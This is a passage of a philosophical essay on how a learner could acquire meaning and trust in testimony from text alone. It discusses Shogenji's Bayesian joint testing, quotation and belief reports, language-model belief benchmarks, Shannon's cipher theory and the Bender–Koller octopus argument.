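Write I for the proposed meaning, C for the credibility of speakers, O for the observation and B for everything the interpreter already believes. Shogenji's critics place C in B, and so have to take it for granted. He takes it out of B and puts it beside I:

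P(I & C | O & B) > P(I & C | B), because P(O | I & C & B) > P(O | B)

The left side of the first inequality is the joint probability of the two halves after the observation, and the right side is their joint probability before it. By Bayes' theorem, the new value is the old one multiplied by P(O | I & C & B) / P(O | B). So if the observation is more likely when both halves are true than it is overall, it raises their joint probability. The calculation doesn't require C to be likely at the start.

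Suppose the interpreter has in mind ten equally plausible meanings for "amer", one of which is bitter, and so gives that meaning a probability of 0.1. The probability that speakers are credible is 0.5, and the two are independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.05. If both are true, a speaker who tastes something bitter says "amer" with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise the probability is 0.2, since people may say the word for other reasons. The overall probability of hearing it is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. After the interpreter hears it once, the probability that both are true rises to 0.045 / 0.235, or about 0.19. If each tasting is a separate test, the probabilities change as follows.

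| Times the speaker has said "amer" on tasting something bitter | "Amer" means bitter and speakers are credible | "Amer" means bitter | Speakers are credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The interpreter has used the same five tastings to learn a word and to gather evidence that speakers are credible. Shogenji infers that a small child who understands speech already has evidence for trusting it, even if she can't explain that evidence. Parents help by naming things the child can see. He says the same about Martians, since anyone who had interpreted their utterances would already have good reason to trust them.

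He treats it as another hypothesis that different people use words the same way. If an interpreter can make sense of many speakers by supposing that they share a language, that is evidence that they do. With this evidence, the traveller can understand a passer-by he has never heard before. The need for such evidence also explains what is wrong in Sam's case. Sam has met thousands of humans who use English sentences with their English meanings, but no aliens who do.

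Shogenji answers the objection about scarce evidence by arguing that people can check reports indirectly. Someone who hears that it is snowing in Maine can look for snow on the roof of a train coming from the north. But they know only from other people that southbound trains usually come from Maine, so the check again seems circular. Shogenji avoids this by assuming only that people *said* both things, not that they were right. If testimony is generally credible, the two statements make snow on the roof probable. If it isn't, they give no special reason to expect any. Suppose the probability of snow on the roof is 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Seeing the snow then raises the probability that testimony is credible from 0.5 to 0.75.

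People base nearly everything they expect, from train times to the contents of tins, partly on testimony, so they make small tests of this kind all day without meaning to. This is a better answer to Coady than Van Cleve's because it connects reports about distant places with things a person can see at home.

### What the tastings can't settle

Shogenji's interpreter does better than Roxanne because the interpreter's test can fail, since the speaker might taste something bitter and not say "amer". In the example, one such failure would lower the probability that "amer" means "bitter" from 0.1 to about 0.06, and the probability of credibility from 0.5 to about 0.48. The interpreter would then try "sweet" or "hot". If no meaning worked for this word or any other, the interpreter would have no reason to think that the speakers were credible, or even that they were making statements. Shogenji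 accepts this, and says that testimony without general credibility is unintelligible. So at this stage the interpreter can discover that the sounds have no regular connection with the world, but not that they are meaningful reports that are mostly false.

The inequality is about the two halves together, and evidence can support a pair of claims while counting against one of them. Suppose credible speakers who use "amer" to mean something other than bitter would say it over a bitter sample with probability 0.05 rather than 0.2. The first "amer" then raises the probability of both halves together from 0.05 to about 0.27, but lowers the probability that speakers are credible from 0.5 to about 0.40. Credibility falls because most of the ways speakers could be credible involved some other meaning, and those are now unlikely. A second "amer" raises the probability of credibility to about 0.68.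 Shogenji's conclusion therefore holds in the long run in this example, but not after every observation.

A more serious difficulty is that a different pair of claims fits the tastings equally well. Suppose "amer" means *not* bitter, and speakers always say the opposite of what they believe. Someone who tastes a bitter leaf believes it is bitter, wants to say it isn't, and so says "amer". The two reversals cancel out, so this pair also gives the observation a probability of 0.9.

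Suppose the interpreter starts by giving the straightforward pair a probability of 0.05 and the reversed pair 0.005. Each tasting multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the ratio stays at ten to one. After five tastings the straightforward pair has a probability of about 0.90, and further tastings can never take it past 0.91. If the two pairs had started out equally likely, each would end with a probability of almost exactly one half. The straightforward pair ends up more likely than the reversed one only because the interpreter thought it was more likely to begin with.

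Lewis would say that a community can't be like this. If everyone says "amer" over bitter things and expects others to do the same, that convention is what makes the word mean bitter. This seems right for a whole community, but it rules out the reversed pair with a claim about what meaning is, and Shogenji set out to rely only on evidence and the rules of probability. It also doesn't rule out a village that has agreed to talk in reverse to one visitor, who would have to overhear the villagers when they thought they were alone to find out. Comparing several witnesses with each other leaves the same ambiguity, since witnesses who are always wrong agree as often as witnesses who are always right.

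The tastings support the hypothesis that speakers are credible about tastes much more directly than the hypothesis that they are credible about history. Graham's honest but confused people would also say "amer" over every bitter leaf, because they are right about what is in front of them. The snow on the train is evidence that speakers are credible about more than what is in front of them, since Graham's people would often be wrong about the weather in Maine. Many claims about the distant past have no such visible consequences, so a reader has to argue that historians resemble the people whose statements someone has been able to check.

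### The diary without the forest

Shogenji assumes that the learner's own perception and memory are credible, and every step of his reply depends on this. In each tasting, the interpreter personally tastes something bitter. The evidence about Maine includes two reports, but it ends with someone looking at a roof.

Sam could use the same method on the diary. If one page describes a fallen oak across a stream at the bottom of the hill, he can walk down and look. Finding the oak would be evidence that the diary is in English and its author is truthful, and evidence against Twenglish and random invention. It would be weaker evidence against fiction, since novelists also describe real places. After confirming twenty such pages, Sam would have decent reason to believe what the diary says about the forest, and weaker reason to believe what it says about the author's home planet.

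A text-only learner has no oak to look for, but the words on the page give it some evidence that it needn't take on trust. Shogenji's treatment of the train separates the fact that someone made a statement from the truth of the statement, and a text-only learner has many facts of the first kind. It can form a hypothesis about one page and test it on the next. If "three" and "ten" have their English meanings and the first page reports that tigers ate three of a party of ten, a later page should have seven people sharing the food.

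Suppose the learner starts with three equally likely hypotheses about the diary: it is a truthful record, carefully written fiction, or meaningless. A later page agrees with an earlier one with probability 0.9 if the diary is a record or fiction, and 0.2 if it is meaningless. After five agreements, the probability that it is meaningless has fallen below 0.001. The other two hypotheses are at almost exactly one half each, and five hundred more agreements would not separate them. Joint testing therefore still works without perception, but it supports only the conclusion that the diary makes sense, which would also be true if it were fiction.

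Two of Lackey's doubts could cancel out. If the aliens reversed every statement in their language and also lied about everything, the diary would record the truth about the tigers, and every page would match an honest diary in English. A text-only learner would need to start with some bias towards plain speaking to prefer the honest diary, much as Reid thought that children do. That bias would be modest to build in, but it would not help the learner tell records from fiction, because a large library contains many novels, and most of their sentences look exactly like statements of fact.

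## Quotation, reported speech and fiction

Novelists write false sentences without lying, because they don't present them as true. Many other writers write down claims that are not their own. Reporters pass on what ministers told them, historians copy out letters they believe are forged, and critics repeat opinions in order to attack them. A writer is *committed* to a claim if they present it as true, so that readers can fairly blame them if it is false. A reader who assumes that writers are committed to every sentence they write will get many facts wrong and will also misunderstand the writers, which is worse for a learner meant to find out how people think.

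### Who is committed to what

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), someone who writes "Jim went to Paris" uses "Jim" to talk about a man, and someone who writes "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about the name. Quotation lets a writer mention whole sentences.

| Form | Example | What the writer is committed to |
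|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The bridge is unsafe. | The bridge is unsafe. |
| Mention | "Unsafe" has six letters. | A fact about the word |
| Direct quotation | Ann said, "The bridge is unsafe." | Ann produced these words. |
| Indirect quotation | Ann said that the bridge is unsafe. | Ann said something with this content, in whatever words. |
| Mixed quotation | Ann said that the bridge "wobbles like a jelly". | Ann said that it wobbles, and the comparison is hers. |
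| Scare quotes | The "repairs" took ten minutes. | Some work took ten minutes, and the writer would not call it repairs. |
| Free indirect speech | Ann stopped. The bridge was going to fall, and nobody cared! | Ann stopped, and this is what she thought. |
| Fiction | The bridge fell at noon. (in a novel) | Nothing about any real bridge |

In the direct and indirect examples, Ann herself is committed to the claim that the bridge is unsafe, provided she was asserting it and not, say, rehearsing a play.

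In free indirect speech, the writer gives a character's words or thoughts in the grammar of ordinary narration, without quotation marks or "she thought". When Jane Austen writes in *Emma* "It was a wretched business indeed!", the judgement is Emma's, and Austen may find the business funny. Because the novel is fiction, Austen doesn't claim that Emma exists either. A novel may also have a narrator who asserts things within the story, and some narrators lie. But novelists usually rely on real facts about places and people, so a reader can learn from a novel that London is foggy or that jealous people search pockets, even though the novelist doesn't assert either as fact.

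### Why "Ann said that p" does not imply p

"Ann said that the bridge is closed" is true if Ann said so, even if the bridge is open. Some other verbs commit the writer to the reported claim, so someone who writes "Ann discovered that the bridge is closed" is also claiming that the bridge is closed.

As with the Tom note, a reader who wants to learn about the bridge from the report has to trust two people. Lepore and Loewer (1989) give an example of this in *You Can Say That Again*. Arabella tells Cinderella that Barbarella said that snow is white, and Cinderella has to trust both Arabella and Barbarella to conclude that snow is white.

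Belief reports also seem to break a rule that holds almost everywhere else. If two names refer to the same thing, swapping one for the other should not make a true sentence false. Superman is Clark Kent, so if Superman is strong, Clark Kent is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois Lane, who doesn't know that the two are one man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false, since she would sincerely deny that he is. If both reports were true, she would also hold contradictory beliefs about Clark Kent's strength, yet she is badly informed rather than irrational.

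The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892 and answered that names change their reference inside such reports. After "Lois believes that", the name "Superman" refers to a way of thinking about the man rather than to the man himself, and "Clark Kent" refers to a different way of thinking about him. Since the two names don't refer to the same thing there, the report is not an exception to the rule.

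On Frege's answer, "the cat" refers to something other than a cat after "Barbarella said that". Lepore and Loewer point out that this makes it hard to understand how a hearer could learn from the report where the cat is. Frege's answer also fits some reports badly. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", we can't learn from his use of "I" how Alice thinks of him.

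Writers reporting speech often describe people in their own words rather than the speaker's. A reporter may write that the mayor promised "a fair hearing" to the disgraced banker, although the mayor called him an old friend. The reader has to decide whether "disgraced" was the mayor's word or the reporter's, and can't tell from the grammar.

### Davidson's accounts

Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, treats "that" as pointing to the reporter's utterance of the words that follow it, so those words can keep their ordinary meanings. "Galileo said that the Earth moves" is true if something Galileo said matches the reporter's utterance of "the Earth moves" in content, which makes the two speakers what Davidson calls *samesayers*. If the reporter says "the third planet from the Sun" instead of "the Earth", "that" points to a different utterance, which may not match anything Galileo said. The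 truth of the report can therefore change even though both phrases refer to the Earth.

One standard objection is that pointing words are more flexible than the "that" in reported speech. If this "that" pointed, someone could say "Galileo said that the Earth moves" while pointing at a slogan on a wall, and mean that Galileo said what is on the wall, but nobody can use the sentence this way. Lepore (1998), in *Indirect quotation*, reports that the account never won general acceptance, and that some critics think it can't be extended to reports of belief. Ann may believe that the bridge is closed without having said anything that the reporter's words could match.

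Davidson's 1979 account of quotation also relies on pointing. He reads "'Bachelor' has eight letters" as "Bachelor. The expression of which that is a token has eight letters", where a token is a particular written or spoken instance. This explains how people can quote a symbol they have never seen, since they can point at anything. It also explains mixed quotation, because a writer can use words and point at them at the same time. A common objection is that people seem to quote without quotation marks. A man who says aloud "My name is Donald" is talking about his name, but he has no marks to point with. Defenders of Davidson reply that the marks are present in the sentence's underlying structure, or that such cases are not really quotation.

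Whatever the right grammar is, Davidson's idea of samesaying shows how much interpretation goes into an indirect report. He imagines a man who says that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. When questioned, the man adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. He probably means an orange, so a reporter who wrote "He said that there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator" would probably be mistaking an odd use of a word for a very strange belief. An indirect report gives readers the reporter's interpretation without the remarks that led to it, whereas direct quotation lets them judge for themselves. A text-only learner that already knew how people write about oranges could correct the mistake if it had the man's own words, since they contain all the evidence.

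### The minister and the memo

Reports often contain other reports. Suppose a newspaper prints this sentence:

> The transport minister has denied writing the leaked memo, in which someone warned that the Harwood bridge "will not last another winter".

If the reporter is honest, a reader may attribute the following beliefs.

| Party | Beliefs a reader may attribute | Beliefs a reader may not attribute |
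|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Someone leaked a memo. It contains the quoted words, as a warning about the bridge. The minister has denied writing it. | The bridge will fail. The bridge is safe. The minister wrote the memo. The minister did not write it. |
| Minister | If her denial was sincere: she did not write the memo. | The bridge is safe. The bridge is unsafe. The memo is genuine. Someone leaked it. |
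| Author of the memo | If the memo is genuine and the author meant it: the bridge will not last another winter. | The bridge should close today. The public should know about it. |
| Person who leaked it | Probably: someone would want to see the memo. | The warning is true. The minister wrote the memo. |

"Leaked" is the reporter's word, so the minister may think the memo is a forgery, or may never have read it. Even if her deputy turns out to be the author, it doesn't follow that the reporter believed the deputy was worried about the bridge, just as Lois can believe that Superman is strong without believing that Clark Kent is.

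To conclude from this sentence that the bridge is in danger, a reader has to accept that the reporter copied the words correctly, that the memo is genuine, that its author was sincere, and that its author knew about bridges. If these are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four hold is about 0.66. The minister's denial is almost no evidence for or against the danger, because she denied only writing the memo.

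A headline could make this much harder. "Minister denies leaked memo" could mean that she denies writing it, denies it is genuine, or denies the bridge is in danger. A reader would have to guess which from what ministers usually deny.

### How far marks on the page can take a reader

A learner could fill in much of the table without knowing what a denial is for. After "Ann said that the bridge is closed", a writer may well continue "but it was open", which would be odd after "The bridge is closed". With enough text, a learner could learn that "said", "claimed" and "denied" don't commit the writer to the clause that follows, and that "discovered" does. It could learn about quotation marks in the same way.

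Such patterns work well on news. For *DirectQuote*, Zhang and Liu (2021) collected nearly 20,000 paragraphs containing quotation marks from 13 news outlets, and annotators found 10,279 direct quotations in them. A fine-tuned language model identified the quotations and their speakers with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But Zhang and Liu had made the task easier by leaving out mixed quotations, which annotators often confused with other parts of the sentence. Annotators could not identify a specific speaker for about 15 per cent of the quotations, as in "Many said: 'Release the prisoners!'"

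Novels are harder because characters often talk for pages without a "she said". *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a model trained on quotations that people had matched to their speakers and tested on novels it had not seen. The quotations, more than 35,000 in all, come from 22 English novels. The model processes all the quotations in a stretch of about 2,000 tokens together and, for each one, picks the mention of a character that refers to its speaker.

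| How the narrator identifies the speaker | Correct attributions |
|---|---|
| By name ("Sarrasine cried") | 99.3% |
| By a pronoun or description ("she said") | 95.5% |
| Not at all | 89.3% |
| All quotations | 94.5% |

Accuracy falls much less than one might expect as the marks disappear. An earlier system that processed only 200 tokens at a time was 66.4 per cent accurate when the narrator didn't identify the speaker. Using more of the conversation seems to make up for many of the missing marks. However, these tests supplied a list of the characters. On passages from other books, without a list, the new model scored 77.5 out of 100 on a different measure, compared with 68.1 for the standard software.

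The model learned only part of this ability from unlabelled text. Before Michel and colleagues trained it on quotations, its internal representations already linked different mentions of the same character, such as a name and a later "she". But they barely distinguished quotations by the same speaker from quotations by different speakers until after training on people's answers. The comparison measures how similar the representations are, so it could miss information encoded in some other form.

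*GraphLit* (2026) comes closer to a speaker model by giving the system a learned representation of each character as extra information. In Michel and colleagues' comparison, it reached 86.5 per cent overall, less than their own model without such representations. A system can therefore attribute most quotations without a separate model of each character. Knowing the characters may still help, since the systems also differed in how much text they were given and how they found the characters.

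One reason not to rely on quotation marks is that they have many uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a packet in a shoebox with the instruction "Do not 'eat'!", where the marks only add emphasis. In another example, someone calls *The Godfather II* a total snooze, and a friend replies that the critic Pauline Kael said this "total snooze" is a defining moment in American cinema. A learner that always attributed quoted words to the subject of "said" would wrongly conclude that Kael found the film boring.

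People also quote without quotation marks. In François Recanati's example, a speaker imitates John's complaints, "Nobody likes me" and "I am miserable", to tell him to stop. If the quotation marks are left out, a reader who doesn't know that John has been complaining will think the speaker is the miserable one. Irony causes the same problem, since someone who writes "Lovely weather" in a storm may be mocking a forecaster whom the text never mentions.

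More marks would not solve the problem. Davidson observed that even "I assert that Entebbe is equatorial" may fail to assert anything, because the "mood of words cannot guarantee mode of utterance". An actor, for example, can say it on stage. If English had a special sign for sincere assertion, novelists would put it in their characters' letters and liars would use it too. Disputed authorship is difficult for a similar reason. A reader can compare the memo's style with the minister's other writing, but also has to consider whether she would admit to having written it.

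Someone who thinks patterns are enough can fairly reply that irony sometimes leaves traces in the text too, such as exaggeration or a later remark that nobody could have taken the statement seriously. The novels suggest that patterns can do much to identify who said something. They are weaker evidence that patterns can establish whether the speaker meant it, because the annotators recorded only who was speaking.

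### Language models on belief and fact

A language model that answers questions about people has to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on this with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. One task uses 1,000 statements, half of them false, in questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes.

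Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results of the published version, which covered 24 models. Newer models (GPT-4o and later) were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. When the question was about someone else ("Mary believes that..."), false beliefs reduced accuracy by only 1.6 per cent in newer models and 15.5 per cent in older ones.

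The newer models could therefore attribute false beliefs to Mary. Their trouble with "I believe" also probably doesn't come from lacking a theory of mind, because a program that only matched the repeated words would answer every question correctly. People often write "I believe the shop shuts at six" to say something about the shop, and would welcome a correction. A model that has learned this usage may be treating the question as a request to check whether X is true.

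Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, found good evidence for something like this. They gave 10 open-weight models the same 1,000 statements, using 18 expressions in place of "believe". Accuracy was 50 points higher on true statements than on false ones with "I vaguely remember" and 28 points higher with "I believe", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". The reversal makes sense if the models were checking facts, since a user who doubts a true statement is wrong.

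In 43 per cent of a sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, they answered correctly 25 per cent of the time after this kind of reasoning and 76 per cent of the time after other kinds. Nguyen and Salim then tested whether fact-checking caused the errors by adding an instruction to the prompt. For false statements with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy was 48.3 per cent without the instruction, 80.7 per cent when it forbade fact-checking and 37.2 per cent when it required fact-checking. The models could mostly distinguish belief from fact, but they often answered a different question from the one asked. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

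*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that language models separate belief from reality by how they route information through a shared internal slot, and that they reuse the slot for beliefs about beliefs.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests something KaBLE doesn't, which is whether a model can tell when a speaker is committed to a sentence at all. It uses a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and this speaker then denies that she does. Her words are no longer odd if she is reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and adding her own comment.

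Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models such sentences about 200 different facts and asked whether what the speaker, Robin, said made sense. The models generally ranked them below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make them more acceptable. When Robin was reading the first half aloud, the share of "yes" answers rose by 40 percentage points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned in writing first. For ordinary sentences, the same change added only 15 points, or 6 with written reasoning. Most of the models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it out.

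The models did not seem to reach these judgements by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in 12 situations, and separately which of those situations she might be in if she said "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". A listener who reasons about the speaker should give matching answers to the two questions. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes that it isn't. Several models answered that she would not say the sentence in this situation, but accepted the situation as a possible explanation of why she had said it. Having the models write out their reasoning made such mismatches more common.

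Zheng and colleagues often found a rule about the paradox in the models' written reasoning instead of a judgement about Robin. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of these texts. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but the mismatches also suggest that the models relied on a rule. Philosophers have discussed Moore's sentence for more than eighty years, so a model can learn from their books that the sentence is absurd to assert but harmless to recite. An equally odd sentence that nobody had written about would better test whether a model can work out this difference from what speakers do.

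## What can be recovered from text alone

Philosophers have stated the rule about Moore's sentence, but most of what readers know about words and writers has never been written down. A text-only learner would have to infer it from patterns in how people write. Codebreakers do something similar, and there is a formula for how much text they need.

### Breaking a cipher

In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another letter, always the same one. The list of replacements is the key, and there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Finding the right one takes about log₂ 26!, or 88.4, well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so a codebreaker starts out lacking 88.4 bits of information.

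The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out in the 1940s how quickly an intercepted message supplies this information. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits, because readers can partly predict it from the letters around it. For example, *u* nearly always follows *q*. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of English. Most wrong keys turn the message into strings that no English writer would produce, so each additional letter rules out more keys:

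- Uncertainty about the key after N letters ≈ H − D × N
- Unicity distance = H / D

The *unicity distance* is the length of ciphertext at which only one plausible key is left. It equals H/D, where H is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per letter. For simple substitution in English, Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* calculates 88.4 bits / 3.2 bits per letter, or about 27.6 letters. Shannon estimated about 27 and reported that experiments put the figure between 20 and 30.

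Shannon also worked through a simpler case, the Caesar cipher, letter by letter. The sender shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed number of places, so there are only 26 keys. Shannon opened a book at random and used a passage that began in the middle of the word "increases", with the letters "creases to". After three letters, four solutions were still fairly probable. After four letters, two remained, and the wrong one was more probable than the right one, at 0.63 to 0.37. The fifth letter left only the right one.

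A codebreaker can recover the key from cipher text alone only if the messages have redundancy. If a sender writes random letters, each equally likely, then D is zero and every key turns the cipher text into an equally probable message, so the codebreaker would learn no more about the key from a million letters than from one. Shannon also considered a language with only two letters, 0 and 1, and a cipher that may or may not swap them. A codebreaker soon finds out whether the sender swapped them if writers use 1 twice as often as 0, but can never find out if writers choose between them at random with equal probability. In general, a codebreaker can't use text to distinguish two keys if exchanging one for the other always turns a message into an equally probable message.

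A codebreaker relies on redundancy, which is a fact about how people write, and so uses a simple model of writers, though it may contain only letter frequencies. Those frequencies come from unenciphered English. Shannon thought that for a message between Martian invaders, the starting probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything. A text-only learner is closer to the Martian case, because it can learn which symbols follow which but has no language of its own to translate them into.

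### Translation without paired texts

Computer scientists have since found ways to match two languages without any translations. They use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. Treating these numbers as coordinates turns a vocabulary into a cloud of points. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts the discovery that the clouds for different languages have nearly the same shape. A rotation lines one up with the other, and researchers can find that rotation without any translated pairs.

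To get from words to sentences, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) used back-translation, in which a system translates a French sentence into clumsy English and then learns to turn that English back into the French. This needs no human translation because the original French sentence is the right answer. The systems scored 28.1 for English and French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A year earlier, the system in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) had scored about 15.6 from French to English. The system in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) scored 22.5 from English to German, half a point more than the winner of a 2014 competition, which had trained on paired sentences.

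Translating between French and English is easier because their speakers write about many of the same things. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) did not assume such overlap. They proved how much data translation would need in two simplified models of language, and concluded that translating animal communication might be feasible if the animals' system is complex enough. Complexity helps because a richly structured system can be matched to another in fewer ways, which is also why redundancy helps a codebreaker.

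More recently, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one text model's embeddings (its internal representations of text) into those of a separately trained model without paired examples. For one pair of models, the translation picked out the right text from 8,192 candidates 95 per cent of the time on the kind of text used in training, but only 8 per cent of the time on medical records. They also assumed they knew what language the hidden texts were in.

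Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, did this for text and pictures without using any pictures paired with their captions. They sorted each model's representations into 30 clusters, paired the clusters so that those similar to each other on one side matched those similar to each other on the other, and then refined the match item by item. On average, about 15 per cent of the captions ended up closer to a picture than its true caption did, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, the figure is 0.06 per cent. The method also correctly classified 47.4 per cent of the pictures in a standard test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

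The match is rough, and the choice of text made it easier, because people had written all the captions to describe photographs. Most books and web pages don't describe a particular visible scene. But the experiment shows that a learner with words and pictures may be able to match them without anyone pointing at a dog and saying "dog".

Researchers disagree about how closely text models resemble image models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that models of different kinds converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the resemblance between text and image models is mostly coarse, and that better language models have stopped moving closer to image models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) find that newer models keep converging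 if the captions are clean and informative, though text and image models still resemble each other much less than two models of the same kind do. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* contains a theorem that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if both kinds of data depict one world and the training examples relate the same states of it. Captions meet that condition only loosely, because they leave out most of what is in a picture.

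### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a learner with only text, and no pictures, can't learn meaning at all. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

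The octopus manages small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller think it would fail here. The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, above all to what speakers use it to communicate.
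2. Nobody can learn how two kinds of thing are related from evidence about only one of them.
3. The training data of a language model contain only linguistic form, meaning marks on a page or their digital equivalent.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning from its training data. More data would not help, because it would be of the same kind.

The octopus story is less convincing than it was in 2020. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help with the bear to GPT-2, a language model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They learn from more than form, because developers fine-tune them and train many of them on images. But their training text also includes survival guides, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversation. The story therefore makes text seem less informative than it is, although the argument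 doesn't depend on the octopus failing.

Bender and Koller allow exceptions to premise 3. A collection of computer code includes tests that pair a program's input with the output it should produce, and a learner could use these to work out something about what the code does. Bender and Koller add that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests. They also exempt datasets in which people have labelled one sentence as following from another.

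Premise 2 is true if one side of the relation is missing altogether. It is less clearly true if both sides are present but nobody has connected them. Bender and Koller discuss a model that has a large collection of text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs, and they thought it would be "patently unfair" to ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Schnaus and colleagues' model also had only separate collections to learn from. It couldn't count jumping dogs either, but it could often tell a picture of a dog from a picture of a lorry.

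Bender and Koller accept that if machine translation without paired texts became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply is consistent, but each such concession leaves fewer abilities that understanding is needed to explain.

### Two replies about meaning

Premise 1 is a definition, and some philosophers reject it. Robert Brandom, for example, holds that the meaning of a sentence lies in what follows from it and what it follows from. Someone who knows that an uncle is a parent's brother, that uncles have nieces or nephews, and that no woman is an uncle knows most of what "uncle" means without looking at one. Text contains plenty of evidence about such connections. The view works well for "uncle" and "Tuesday" but less well for "red", since a person could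 know every sentence about red and still be unable to pick out a ripe tomato.

Another reply accepts that words refer to things outside language but denies that each user has to connect them to those things personally. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, 2023) describes a man, Luke, whose only knowledge of the mathematician Peano comes from reading the false sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, rather than about the person who proved the theorem. He refers to Peano because a chain of speakers connects the name to the man. A language model that learned the name from the same community could refer to Peano in the same way.

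Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), apply a similar idea to text that a program produces. A program that only copies existing text can print a meaningful "Shakespeare", because the word traces back to someone who used it to refer to Shakespeare. This answers the objection that a model's words are about nothing, but it also means that a program can produce a word that refers to Shakespeare without having learned anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish their question, whether a model's words refer, from Bender and Koller's, whether a model can learn what words refer to.

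Christopher Potts and colleagues gave a more cautious reply in their chapter on understanding for *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They thought it far from obvious that such models could come to understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

### Swapping what words refer to

Hilary Putnam gave such a reason, at least for reference, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that even if someone knew which sentences were true in each possible situation, this would not settle what the words refer to. For example, he reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" sometimes refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing the situations in which the sentence is true.

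For example, a world might contain just two animals, a dog named Rex and a cat named Tib. Rex barks and chases Tib. We can pair the two animals as partners and use this pairing to reinterpret every word.

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | The dog | The cat |
| "Tib" | The cat | The dog |
| "barks" | Applies to whatever barks | Applies to whatever has a partner that barks |
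| "chases" | The first animal chases the second | The first animal's partner chases the second's partner |

"Rex barks" is true on the swapped interpretation, because it now means that the cat has a partner that barks. "Rex chases Tib" is also true, and "Tib barks" is still false. The same method works for any number of things. Let π be any one-for-one exchange of the things in the world. If a name referred to *a*, let it refer to π(*a*). If a predicate applied to a set of things, let it apply to the things π exchanges them for. Then *a* was in the old set exactly when π(*a*) is in the new one, so every sentence keeps its truth value, and adding more sentences can't rule out the new interpretation.

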